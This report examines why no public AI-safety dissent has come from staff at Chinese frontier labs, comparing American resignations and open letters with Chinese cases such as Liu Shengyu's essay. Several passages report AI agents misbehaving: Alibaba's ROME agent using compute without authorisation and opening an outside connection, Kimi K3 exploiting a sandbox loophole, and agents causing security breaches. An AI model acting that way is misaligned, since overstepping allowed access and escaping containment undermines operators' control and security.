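# Why no public safety dissent has come from inside Chinese frontier AI labs

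## Safety dissent at AI companies and the Chinese labs in question

Public safety dissent means a current or former employee of an AI company openly criticising the company or the industry over dangers from AI. It has become common in the United States since 2024. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have signed open letters and published their reasons for resigning. All three are frontier labs, meaning companies or company units that train general-purpose AI models among the strongest available. No comparable act has come to light at DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu, Moonshot or the other Chinese frontier labs.

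The contrast drew press comment in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces the post, showing 172 million views. Two colleagues who still worked at Anthropic publicly backed parts of it (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). One of them, Evan Hubinger, leads the company's research on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent.

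Two weeks later Chen Yuli (陈, 2026), in *AI末日论吵翻美国，中国为何静悄悄？*, asked on the Chinese business site Huxiu why China stayed quiet while America fought over AI doom. Chen wrote that Chinese companies had seen few departures like Coxon's and no so-called whistleblowers among their staff. The *New York Times* had already run a piece headed "Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?" in March, part of which appears in New Savanna's *The Chinese are optimistic about AI, no Doomers* (2026). Lin (2026), in *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik*, put the question to Chinese engineers and AI safety specialists. They told her they knew about the existential risks but saw loss of control as an American problem for the time being. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct it.

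These are journalists' impressions. Neither Chen nor Lin describes a systematic search, and they would have found little trace of a post that a platform deleted within hours.

### What counts as dissent

Dissent of this kind takes four forms. In an open letter, several people sign a shared demand, though some may do so anonymously. In a resignation statement, someone gives danger from AI as a reason for leaving. In a leak, someone passes internal information to the press or the public without permission. In a report to an outside body, someone gives such information to a regulator, a legislator or another party with power to act. These reports are often confidential, so any public record will undercount them, in America as well as in China.

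Whistleblowing is narrower than dissent because it requires an insider to disclose wrongdoing or danger to someone who could act on it. The headline of Axios' *Scoop* (2026) calls Coxon a whistleblower, yet he told the outlet that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He mostly revealed how frightened his colleagues were in private, which makes him a dissenter whether or not he exposed a secret.

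The definition excludes labour protest, technical disclosure and a company's own safety statements. Labour protest, over hours, pay or layoffs, is about how a company treats its workers. Technical disclosure is the publication of a model's flaws in a paper or test report, usually with the employer's approval and without accusing the employer of wrongdoing. In the same week that Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for a slower pace, but this counts as a company statement because he was speaking as one of OpenAI's leaders.

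One borderline case is "We Will Not Be Divided", a letter signed by hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees. It urged both companies to refuse Pentagon demands to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The signers took the danger seriously, but their main target was a government customer and they were asking their employers to hold firm, so the letter falls just outside the category of safety dissent.

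### The American letters and resignations

The first large act of dissent was *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter of June 2024 from 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They listed risks from deeper inequality to loss of control of AI systems and possible human extinction, but their demands were about speech. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, they asked AI companies to support open criticism and not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. About half of the signatories withheld their names. OpenAI replied that it had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee that included board members.

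The signers' particular grievance was that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements restricting what they could say. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had just backed away from a policy that threatened the equity of those who refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign. He kept his equity in the end, according to *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (Budongjing 不懂经, 2026), a Chinese digest of interviews with eight former lab employees.

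In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who headed safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned with a letter warning that the world was in peril. His dissent was public, but Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* points out that he did not say exactly why he was leaving.

On 28 July 2026, lab employees asked the US government in "Pacing the Frontier" to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. A copy of the signatory list saved that day has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The next day, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers included senior executives.

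That letter criticizes the industry's course, but the number of signatures is rather weak evidence of how many people would defy an employer. OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it as companies by the next day, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's Pachocki also signed it, if the list in Zhao Ying's (赵) *Anthropic研究员因“失控”AI担忧辞职，安全隐忧蔓延顶级实验室* is right. Still, nearly a quarter of the first day's signers chose not to be identified, even with their bosses' names on the letter.

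Coxon's resignation cost him more, because he left Anthropic after four months and, he told Axios, his shares there would have vested after six. He still held equity in OpenAI. Within a week two more researchers, Josh Engels of Google DeepMind and Joe Benton of Anthropic, had left for METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Benton had led a team working on how to supervise AI systems smarter than people. Liu Xiaojie's *一边警告AI失控一边继续训练* (刘, 2026) reports that Engels put the chance of losing control of AI above 20 percent. Benton said he wanted to make sure from outside that the public understood the risks.

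On 3 October David Robinson explained in *The Atlantic* why he had left OpenAI. He had worked there for three and a half years, led the drafting of the company's framework for dangerous capabilities and overseen the safety reports for twelve frontier releases. According to Budongjing, he objected to a culture of releasing models first and fixing problems later. He thought a frontier lab should run more like a nuclear plant or a busy airport, where one person's mistake does not lead to disaster. He said he and his colleagues were too busy with the next release to consider such large changes.

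Liu, Zhao and Budongjing all wrote for Chinese readers, in the mainstream business press or on Huxiu. An engineer in Hangzhou or Beijing could have followed nearly all of the 2026 departures in Chinese, often within a day or two, so ignorance of the American example probably doesn't explain the lack of public dissent at Chinese labs.

### Six Chinese labs

*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) counts more than a dozen Chinese organisations that have released powerful models openly. Six Chinese developers matter most for this report.

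| Lab | Owner | Listed or private, early 2026 | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Hangzhou start-up that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer | Private | DeepSeek V and R series, open-weight |
| Qwen team | Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company | Parent listed in New York and Hong Kong | Qwen, largely open-weight, with some closed models |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Beijing start-up with roots in Tsinghua University | Listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 | GLM, largely open-weight |
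| Moonshot | Beijing start-up; Alibaba is an investor | Private | Kimi, open-weight |
| MiniMax | Shanghai start-up | Listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 | MiniMax M series, open-weight |
| Seed | ByteDance, the company behind TikTok and Douyin | Private parent | Doubao, closed, plus some smaller open models |

At the end of 2025 the four start-ups each employed hundreds of people. Alibaba and ByteDance each have more than 100,000 employees, but only a small part of them work on frontier models. During the visit described in Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, the meetings at Z.ai and Moonshot were informal, over pizza or fried fish, while Alibaba came across as a behemoth. In a firm of a few hundred people, a worried researcher may be able to raise a concern directly with the founder, and nobody outside would hear of it.

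An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) says China's push for such models contrasts clearly with the approach of the larger American firms, which mostly keep theirs closed. If outsiders can examine a released model themselves, a dissenting insider has less exclusive knowledge to reveal about it. Insiders still have exclusive knowledge of what happened in training and of the models the company has not released.

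The openness may be shrinking. Observatory Agent Phenomenology's *China AI* (2026), a news digest compiled by software agents, reports that Alibaba Cloud and Zhipu went proprietary in April 2026 while Moonshot kept publishing model weights. This is weak evidence of a change in strategy because it comes from a machine-written headline.

How far these labs trail the American ones depends on the measure. In December 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues found the best Chinese models tied for first place with the leading American ones on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes, though they warned that developers can game such rankings. Qiu Bing (邱, 2026), in *同题异解*, put the gap between the two countries' top models at about 2.7 percentage points in March 2026. Chinese developers had built seven of the 28 highest-ranked models that month, according to Caixin Global's *Why Beijing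 Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026). Lin reports that American models still led on overall benchmarks in late September.

All of those comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Staff at the American labs also see unreleased models. Nolan reports that on 28 August OpenAI began training a system it considered significantly more powerful than anything it had released. Coxon had come to fear the next models. In July, ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* could treat a Chinese equivalent of Mythos, an Anthropic model noted for its skill at cyberattack, only as a scenario. The gap between what American and Chinese employees have seen is therefore probably wider than the leaderboards suggest. Chinese staff may still have had cause for alarm. Lin writes that AI agents from leading Chinese and American labs had caused a string of security breaches in the two months before Amodei's September call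 for a slowdown.

### From noticing a danger to speaking about it

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that when an organisation goes wrong, its members can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it by complaining (voice). In his account, loyalty makes people slower to leave and more willing to argue first.

The American cases mix voice and exit. Kokotajlo first raised his concerns inside OpenAI, where by his account the leaders listened carefully, agreed and then did nothing. He later left and criticised the company from outside. Hubinger spoke up and kept his job. Public safety dissent is voice that outsiders can hear, whether or not the speaker leaves. The Chinese record is hard to interpret because a researcher in Beijing could argue with a manager without leaving any public trace, and outsiders couldn't distinguish someone who quit DeepSeek over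 safety without saying so from someone who quit for better pay.

Before dissenting in public, an insider has to notice a danger, think it serious, believe that speaking will help, accept the consequences and find an outlet. The chance that a given employee speaks out is the product of the chances of passing each of these five steps, given that the employee has passed the earlier ones. If, to use invented numbers, half of those who reach each step pass it, about three employees in a hundred speak out. If 30 percent pass each step, roughly two in a thousand do. Near-total silence could therefore come from one complete barrier or from five moderate ones, and an observer cannot tell which from the silence alone.

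The chain is a simplification, and the belief that speaking will help is its least necessary part. Coxon recalled, in interviews that Budongjing summarises, that he planned to stop taking part, resign and probably tell people, and that he had no idea what would come after that. Some people speak because they can no longer bear to stay quiet, whatever they expect to achieve.

Five explanations for the Chinese silence bear on different parts of this chain. Political risk gives critics more to fear, since they may face the state as well as an employer, and it can also close off outlets. Career and workplace norms add the risk of losing jobs and references, and they may persuade people that complaint changes nothing. If Chinese researchers worry less about catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes mass harm, most of them drop out near the start because they do not notice the danger or do not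 think it serious. National development goals and distrust of American warnings weaken the belief that speaking will help, since a public call for caution can look like a favour to a rival that is already ahead. The fifth explanation is that worried insiders may speak through other outlets, namely academic, state or company bodies such as the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions launched in February 2025 that describes itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

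## Establishing what people inside Chinese labs have said in public

These explanations are needed only if people inside the labs have in fact stayed silent. As of early December 2026, no resignation, open letter or leak over the dangers of AI has come to light at DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax or ByteDance. Most of the cases that come close involve DeepSeek or Huawei, a large developer outside these six. For Moonshot, MiniMax and ByteDance, there is little evidence of silence beyond Chen Yuli's remark in September that no whistleblowers had appeared among Chinese AI staff, and Chen was describing the industry in general.

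Some people inside Chinese labs have publicly warned about lost jobs and concentrated power. One person who claimed to work at Huawei also publicly accused the company of passing off other companies' models as its own.

### Liu Shengyu's essay

Early on 14 September 2026, China time, a DeepSeek engineer named Liu Shengyu posted an essay on his personal WeChat blog whose title translates as "I Have to Bury My Talent in Yesterday". The full text appears in Long Yue's (龙) *DeepSeek核心工程师长文刷屏*, on the financial news site Wallstreetcn. Liu had captained Peking University's supercomputing team and joined DeepSeek in April 2025. He writes kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on its chips. He had just written DeepSeek V4.1's main attention kernel, which computes how the parts of a text relate to each other.

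Liu expected AI to write kernels as well as he did within six months or a year. A year earlier it could look up documentation and find bugs for him. Now it could read the chip's low-level code, measure where each instruction stalled and do the optimising itself. He saw that he was speeding this up, since better kernels make training faster, which brings his replacement closer. He carried on because he enjoyed the work as other people enjoy a video game, and because holding back would achieve nothing, as other companies' models would overtake him anyway. He wrote that with everyone so determined to destroy themselves, he had no choice but to join the arms race.

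In the essay, that line is about people destroying their own profession, though out of context it could pass for one of Coxon's. Liu thought he would keep a job but lose his trade and become a "mecha pilot" who steers AI agents. He compared himself to a master knitter who can still beat his competitors once everyone has a knitting machine, but no longer gets to sit by the window and knit. His other worries were also fairly close to his own work. He expected students to hand their programming exercises to AI, and he feared that poor engineers equipped with AI would fill important systems with bad code several times faster than before.

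At the end, Liu turned to politics and imagined two extremes for society. One was communism, with much higher living standards. The other was the world of the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, in which a few technology companies keep the best AI for themselves. In Irene Zhang's translation in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026), he said he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply frontier AI openly and cheaply. He likened Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. He wrote that he had chosen DeepSeek and stayed there because it gives its models away.

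The post drew more than 100,000 readers on WeChat and topped the trending list on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, according to Yang Liang's *DeepSeek 刘胜与 《我不得不把才华埋葬在昨天》文章引热议* (杨, 2026). Prominent Chinese outlets, including the state-owned Yicai, then published sympathetic articles. Zhang reports that as of 18 September the post was still online and DeepSeek had neither supported Liu nor asked him to remove it.

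Liu had already tried to calm the argument in a follow-up on the evening of 15 September. He wrote that he had not meant to complain about unemployment or set DeepSeek against Anthropic, but to say goodbye to the time when he wrote code by hand. He added, as Yang notes, that the views were his own and not his employer's. No account mentions pressure on him to write the follow-up, and he had an ordinary reason to clarify his post, since it had turned into a geopolitical argument.

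Whether the essay counts as public safety dissent depends on how broadly one reads "industry" and "danger". Liu is a current employee who wrote under a traceable identity and described a race that no participant can leave. He also criticised companies in his own industry over concentrated power, which is another danger from AI. But those companies were foreign competitors, and he presented his employer, DeepSeek, as part of the remedy without asking it to change anything.

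The premise therefore needs narrowing. Some staff at Chinese labs have spoken publicly about where AI is heading, and some have criticised AI companies for it, but no identifiable insider is known to have publicly criticised a Chinese lab, or the Chinese industry, over catastrophic risk.

### The "whistle-blowers" of Wuzhen

Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, had come close to public dissent over safety earlier, at a much more official event. On 7 November 2025 he spoke at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, which the Chinese government organises. He stood in for DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and sat beside the heads of five other technology companies. Chen said he was very positive about the technology but took a negative view of what it could do to society, according to RTHK's *DeepSeek rep warns of huge job losses as AI improves* (2025), which carried a Reuters report.

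Geopolitechs' *China's "Hangzhou Six Young Dragons" Share the Stage* (2025) sets out his reasoning. Chen gave technology companies a different duty in each of three periods:

- For the next three to five years, while people and AI enjoy a honeymoon, companies should act as "evangelists" and spread the technology.
- In five to ten years, as AI begins to replace workers, they should be "whistle-blowers" and tell society which jobs and skills are losing their value.
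- In ten to twenty years, when AI may have taken over most work and unsettled the social order, they should become "guardians" who keep people safe and help to rebuild society.

Chen was proposing that companies act as whistleblowers by informing the public about the labour market, not inviting employees to report on their employers. He also said that slowing or stopping AI was unrealistic because of the profits driving it, according to tech360.tv's *DeepSeek Warns of AI Job Losses, Calls for Public Whistle-blowers* (2025), an AI-assisted summary of a *South China Morning Post* report.

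His remarks went beyond employment, as he argued that earlier inventions were tools of human intelligence but that AI could become an independent intelligence and surpass people. This comes close to the worry about loss of control, but he drew an economic conclusion from it, that AI might not create enough new jobs to replace the old ones. *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse* (Thorbecke, 2025) describes the subject as one Beijing had spent years trying to bury.

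Even so, Chen was speaking for the company, and reporters treated the warning that way. Stephen G. calls Chen a DeepSeek spokesperson in *China on AI Job Loss*, and DIGITIMES attributes the warning to the company in its headline, *As AI advances, DeepSeek calls for moral accountability*. The warning therefore falls outside the definition of dissent, as Pachocki's essay at OpenAI did for the same reason. Chen's appearance does show that DeepSeek was willing to let a researcher forecast severe social disruption from its own product in front of officials and the foreign press.

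### The letter about Huawei's Pangu model

The closest thing to an American-style leak came from Huawei, and it was about copying. On 30 June 2025 Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a language model it said it had trained on its own Ascend chips. A group called HonestAGI then compared the model's parameters with those of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B and found a correlation of 0.927. Similar comparisons in the industry rarely exceed 0.7, according to *INSIDE AI #16* (2025), a newsletter from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders at AI companies. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed the model, denied plagiarism on 5 July and said it had referred to other open-source code in line with the relevant standards, as Zhang Yushuo (2025) reports in *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*.

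An anonymous letter on GitHub, the American-owned site where programmers share code, gave a different account. Its author claimed to belong to the Pangu team at Noah's Ark Lab, according to the translated opening in Feedbagel's *Huawei Accused of Cloning and Renaming Qwen and DeepSeek Models*. In AI Whistleblower Initiative's summary of the letter, the author alleged that a group called the Small Model Lab had repeatedly presented competitors' trained models as Huawei's own, first Qwen 2.5 and later DeepSeek-V3. The author had heard from colleagues that the group deliberately trained on dirty data to remove traces of Qwen. Another team, the author said, had worse access to computing power and struggled to train two large models from scratch on Ascend chips.

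If the author was who they said they were, this was whistleblowing, because an insider disclosed alleged wrongdoing in detail and contradicted the company's official line. It was not safety dissent, because the complaint was about dishonesty and the unfair treatment of colleagues. The author also hoped that Huawei's chips would one day match Nvidia's for training, which suggests they did not want to slow AI down.

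Accounts of the affair do not reveal what happened to the author. Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, took over responsibility for Pangu in autumn 2025 and later acknowledged that the model had not performed well enough, according to DIGITIMES's *Huawei's PanguLM comeback hinges on Richard Yu after credibility hit* (2026). Wang Yunhe, who had directed Noah's Ark Lab and led Pangu, left the company. Particle.news' *Huawei Noah's Ark Lab Director and Pangu AI Lead Wang Yunhe Resigns* gives no reason for his departure and does not connect it to the letter.

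The Pangu letter shows that a route for public dissent existed. Someone with apparent inside knowledge of a Chinese AI developer posted a long accusation in Chinese on a foreign platform, and readers abroad were discussing it within weeks. An engineer frightened by a model's behaviour could have tried the same thing. But one letter does not show that doing so is safe, or that it would remain possible for a different subject.

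### Departures from Alibaba's Qwen team

Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, announced on X in March 2026 that he was stepping down. His farewell was a few words long and gave no reason. Other senior members of the team left in the same period, and press coverage mostly linked the departures to a reorganisation.

Without a stated safety reason, these departures do not count as dissent, but they do not show contentment either. Wang Yunhe's exit from Huawei is just as hard to interpret. If either man later explains why he left, his case will need another look.

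### An anonymous comment on an American newsletter

In *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, published in Interconnects in May 2026, the American AI researcher Nathan Lambert described a tour of Chinese labs, including Moonshot, Zhipu and the Qwen team. He found that far fewer researchers than in America had sophisticated opinions about the long-term social risks of their models, or wanted to influence them. The researchers he met seemed puzzled when he raised such questions.

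In a comment under Lambert's essay on Interconnects, a reader who claimed to work at one of the labs he had mentioned disagreed with him on two points. The reader wrote that rivalry between Chinese labs was real, and that Lambert had perhaps missed it because people did not want to show it to a visitor. The reader also doubted that China's strong engineering culture would be enough to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The reader thought that would take "people who are mature enough to take responsibility for intelligence", with an understanding of science, society, politics and morality, but wrote that a pure engineering mindset and power often overwhelm such perspectives in practice.

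This comment is closer to safety dissent than anything else in the Chinese record. Liu criticised foreign companies, but this writer criticised the culture of Chinese labs and questioned their fitness to handle a very powerful technology. However, the comment names no company, incident or specific danger, and it is unclear whose power the writer has in mind. Nobody has confirmed that the writer works at a lab. It would be a stretch to count the comment as a case.

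If researchers hid their rivalries from a friendly visitor, some may have hidden their worries too. Lambert's impression that engineers were puzzled could then partly reflect their politeness.

### Risk disclosed with the employer's approval

Chinese labs have also described dangerous behaviour in their own systems. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a 2026 DeepSeek paper co-authored by Liang warns that the behaviour of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, can be "untrustworthy". The article quotes only that word of the warning. In an engineering paper, it could introduce a serious warning or just explain why an agent should run inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. In either case, the statement cannot be dissent against the company, because Liang is its chief executive.

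Researchers affiliated with Alibaba were more specific in their technical report on ROME, an experimental agent. The team learned from security alerts that, during training, the agent had used computing power for unauthorised purposes and opened a connection to an outside machine, without any instruction to do either. They concluded that current agent models remain underdeveloped in safety and controllability. This mild criticism of the whole field appeared as a research finding in a paper about how well their system worked.

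Outsiders have also found problems. According to Thorbecke, Frontier Security, an American company, reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had exploited a loophole in its sandbox during cybersecurity tests. Outsiders could test the model themselves, so the finding did not depend on disclosure by Moonshot's staff.

Management has spoken about safety too. Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, signed the 2025 statement against building superintelligence, and in July 2026 Tang Jie, a leading figure at the company, told staff in an internal letter that safety governance would be one of four priorities for the next two years. The other three were long-running tasks, autonomous agents and "complete self-training", according to *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”*, an article on the Chinese business site 钛媒体. Many American researchers would regard the last two as among the main reasons to worry about safety. Tang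 asks staff to pursue them together with safety, much as American labs do.

These disclosures make it hard to argue that Chinese labs forbid all talk of AI misbehaving. But a paragraph in a technical report reaches a narrow audience of specialists, and it doesn't commit its writers to a view on whether the company should stop. Chen Yuli observes that technical teams in China rarely volunteer to tell the public what serious harm their own models might do.

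### What a search would miss

A search finds what somebody has published, copied or forwarded. Because of several features of the Chinese internet, this is a smaller share of what people say in China than in America.

Deletion is the most obvious obstacle to establishing what people have said. In 2019 Hu Ling, a human resources employee at a Huawei research unit, posted an open letter on the company's internal message board accusing executives of covering up how much overtime people worked. The letter quickly disappeared, and TechCentral knew its wording from a screenshot. Material on foreign platforms can disappear too. Trivium China's *Is Huawei's Pangu model a Qwen knockoff?* (2025) notes that HonestAGI's technical paper on Pangu had appeared on a GitHub account that was gone by 8 July 2025. Even harmless material can disappear. After a popular Chinese technology outlet wrote about Lambert's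 tour on WeChat, one commenter on Interconnects said the article had been banned and another could not open the link.

A text can also exist in more than one version. In Zhang's translation of Liu's essay, Liu breaks off his description of communism because he worries the post will not get past the censors. That aside is missing from the text Long reprinted. Liu may have edited the post, or the outlet may have cut the line. Someone who read only the reprint would not know that Liu had censored himself.

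Employees may also speak in channels that outsiders can't see or verify. Wang Yunhe announced his departure from Huawei on WeChat Moments, a feed visible only to a user's contacts, and the news site IT Home reported it after a reader sent a tip. A safety complaint posted there or in a group chat would have become public only if someone who saw it passed it on. Maimai, a Chinese professional network, lets people write about their employers anonymously, but an outsider can rarely tell whether a post really comes from, say, a DeepSeek engineer.

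Keyword searches can also miss relevant statements. In the reprinted version of his essay, Liu put asterisks inside the Chinese words for "Hitler" and "atomic bomb", so a search for either word would miss the comparison. He also masked Anthropic's name once, but a search would still find it in the next paragraph, where he spelled it out. Chinese researchers may also use different terms from Americans for the same dangers. Thorbecke cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who argues that Western observers underestimate Chinese work on self-improving AI, partly because researchers in China describe it differently.

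Foreign coverage does little to fill these gaps. Few correspondents read engineers' blogs, and those who report on one tend to focus on the international angle. ABC Color's *Un ingeniero de la china DeepSeek alerta contra la concentración* (2026), a Spanish wire story on Liu, led with his warning about American companies, although most of his essay was about kernels and his own future.

Two things make it easier to find what lab staff have said in public. Many of the core workers at Chinese labs are in their mid-twenties, spend a great deal of time on X and discuss technical subjects comfortably in English, according to Interconnected (2026). They can therefore reach foreign readers directly. Chinese readers also copy interesting posts quickly, as the Hu Ling screenshot shows. Such cases don't show that most deleted posts survive somewhere, because nobody can cite the posts that disappeared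 without a copy.

Finding no dissent is weaker evidence that none occurred when dissent is less likely to leave a trace. Suppose each act of dissent has a probability *p* of leaving a trace that a searcher would find, and that the acts are independent. The chance of finding none of *n* acts is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If half of all acts leave a trace, a searcher would miss all of five acts only about 3 percent of the time. If one in ten does, the searcher would miss all five 59 percent of the time, and it would take 22 acts to push that chance below 10 percent. These values of *p* are invented. Independence is also doubtful, since a single order to platforms could remove many posts at once, which would make an empty search even less informative.

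The value of *p* must also depend on the form of dissent. A letter signed by hundreds of people at several labs would be very hard to hide, because every signatory and everyone who declined to sign would know about it. So would a resignation statement that reached an audience as large as Coxon's. A careful search in Chinese and English can rule out events like these with some confidence. It is less reliable for a critical post by a little-known engineer that stayed up for an hour, and almost useless for a memo to a founder, a resignation with an unstated motive or a confidential report to a ministry. Finding nothing is therefore good evidence that Chinese labs have had no large public revolt over safety, but we can infer little from it about how many individuals have objected.

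The table sets the known cases against the four forms of dissent. "No" means that the public record shows nothing of that form.

| Case | Open letter | Resignation statement | Leak | Report to an outside body | Why it is not a clear case of public safety dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu Shengyu, DeepSeek, September 2026 | No; a personal essay | No; he stayed | No | No | Criticised American rivals and defended his employer |
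| Chen Deli, DeepSeek, November 2025 | No | No | No | No; a conference speech | Spoke for the company, mainly about jobs |
| Anonymous author, Huawei Pangu, 2025 | In format only; one unnamed author | No | Yes, if the author was an insider | No | Alleged copying and unfair treatment |
| Lin Junyang and others, Alibaba Qwen, 2026 | No | Departure announced without a safety reason | No | No | Motives not publicly tied to danger |
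| Self-described lab employee, May 2026 | No; a reader's comment | No | No | No | Unverified, and named no specific danger |
| DeepSeek paper on agents, 2026 | No | No | No | No | Company research with the chief executive as co-author |
| ROME report, Alibaba-affiliated team | No | No | No | No | Research disclosure that accused nobody |

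## Estimating how much dissent to expect

The six Chinese labs probably employ far fewer people on frontier models than the large American labs do, and even in America public safety dissenters are a tiny share of staff. Before looking for a specifically Chinese cause, we should estimate how many dissenters a group of that size would normally include. That requires a base rate, meaning the share of people in a comparison group who dissent publicly.

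### Dissenters by company

The count below covers people who have publicly dissented on safety under their own names since January 2024. It leaves out signatures on "Pacing the Frontier", because OpenAI and Anthropic both supported that letter. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

OpenAI has had the most public safety dissent. Jan Leike, who had co-led its team for controlling AI systems much smarter than people, resigned in May 2024 and said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). *A Right to Warn* followed a month later with 13 signatories, seven of them named. Of those seven, Daniel Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had worked at OpenAI, and Ramana Kumar and Neel Nanda came from Google DeepMind. In January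 2025 Steven Adler announced that he had left OpenAI and called the race between labs a risky gamble (Fortune, 2025). Jason Wolfe, who still works at OpenAI, wrote in September 2026 that the pace of development was frightening, in a post that appears in 凤凰网's *Anthropic研究员辞职刷屏，4天7位AI大牛警告，AI或灭绝人类？* (2026). David Robinson followed in October.

At Anthropic, Mrinank Sharma, Jacob Coxon and Joe Benton left, while Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks spoke up and stayed. Nolan reports Marks as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". The dissenters from Google DeepMind include Josh Engels and Alex Turner, in addition to the two signatories of 2024. Turner left in June 2026 and wrote in September that many researchers believed the systems they were building could kill everyone on Earth.

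Andrew Trask compiled the staff figures for the first three companies from LinkedIn on 28 July 2026, and thezvi reproduces his tally. The signatures come from the copy of the letter's list that akrolsmir saved the same day.

| Company | Staff | Named dissenters since 2024 | Signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10,473 | 9 | 330 |
| Anthropic | 5,567 | 5 | 533 |
| Google DeepMind | 10,219 | 4 | 191, from all of Google |
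| Meta | No figure for AI staff | 0 | 62 |
| xAI | No reliable figure | 0 | 0 |
| Microsoft | No figure for AI staff | 0 over catastrophic risk | 1 |
| Amazon | No figure for AI staff | 0 over catastrophic risk | 1 |
| Mistral | No reliable figure | 0 | 1, anonymous |

Total headcounts would mislead for Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, since most of their employees do not work on frontier models. The zeros in the table leave out public dissent about AI that was not about catastrophe. In March 2024 Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, told the US Federal Trade Commission that the company's image generator produced violent and sexual pictures. In November 2025 more than 1,000 Amazon employees signed a letter warning that the company's rush into AI would harm democracy, jobs and the climate. The table also leaves out two former xAI employees who complained to *The Verge* in February 2026 about the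 company's disregard for safety, because they did not give their names. It does not count the xAI co-founders Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, who left that same month, because their farewells were what Tech Brew (2026) called amicable-sounding.

These numbers are a minimum, because they rest on press coverage, and journalists' lists differ in whom they include. Nikitas (2026), in *Ο 27χρονος Τζέικομπ Κόξον που εγκατέλειψε την Anthropic πετώντας «βόμβες»*, lists Coxon and nine other scientists who quit with warnings, and stresses that they share no common demand. Budongjing summarises interviews with eight former lab employees, some of whom left over military work or because they thought they could study unemployment better from outside. As of March 2026 no academic analysis of the departures existed, according to *The People Who Built These Systems Are Leaving Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Assigning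 people to companies also takes some judgement. The Hill lists Anthropic among the employers of the signatories of *A Right to Warn*, presumably because Nanda once worked there. The letter's six anonymous signatories all gave OpenAI as their present or former employer, and including them would raise OpenAI's total from 9 to 15.

Many more people probably objected without going public. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* says that whistleblowers typically raise a concern informally, usually more than once, then try the official channel, and approach the press only when that has failed.

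### Who signed the superintelligence statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developing it could be done safely and controllably. Anyone in the world could sign, which makes the statement a fairer basis for comparing countries than a petition to one government.

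The Future of Life Institute later looked for staff of eight developers among the signatories. It found six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI, but nobody from those companies' leadership. It found no one from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. Zhipu's signatory was its chief executive, Zhang Peng.

So on this statement DeepSeek and Alibaba look just like Meta and xAI. Very few employees signed at any lab. Based on July 2026 headcounts, the signing rate at the three American labs would produce about 1.7 signatures from 3,000 Chinese lab staff.

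Zhang's signature was not dissent, because he runs the company. Still, he went further than any leader of the three American labs, and signing fits Zhipu's earlier conduct. In January 2025, the Carnegie Endowment described Zhipu as the only Chinese frontier company to have signed earlier international safety commitments. An engineer at Zhipu who thinks superintelligence should wait can point out that the boss has said so in public, which should make speaking up safer there than at DeepSeek. But the company's plans for "complete self-training" seem hard to reconcile with a ban, and no Zhipu employee is known to have pointed that out.

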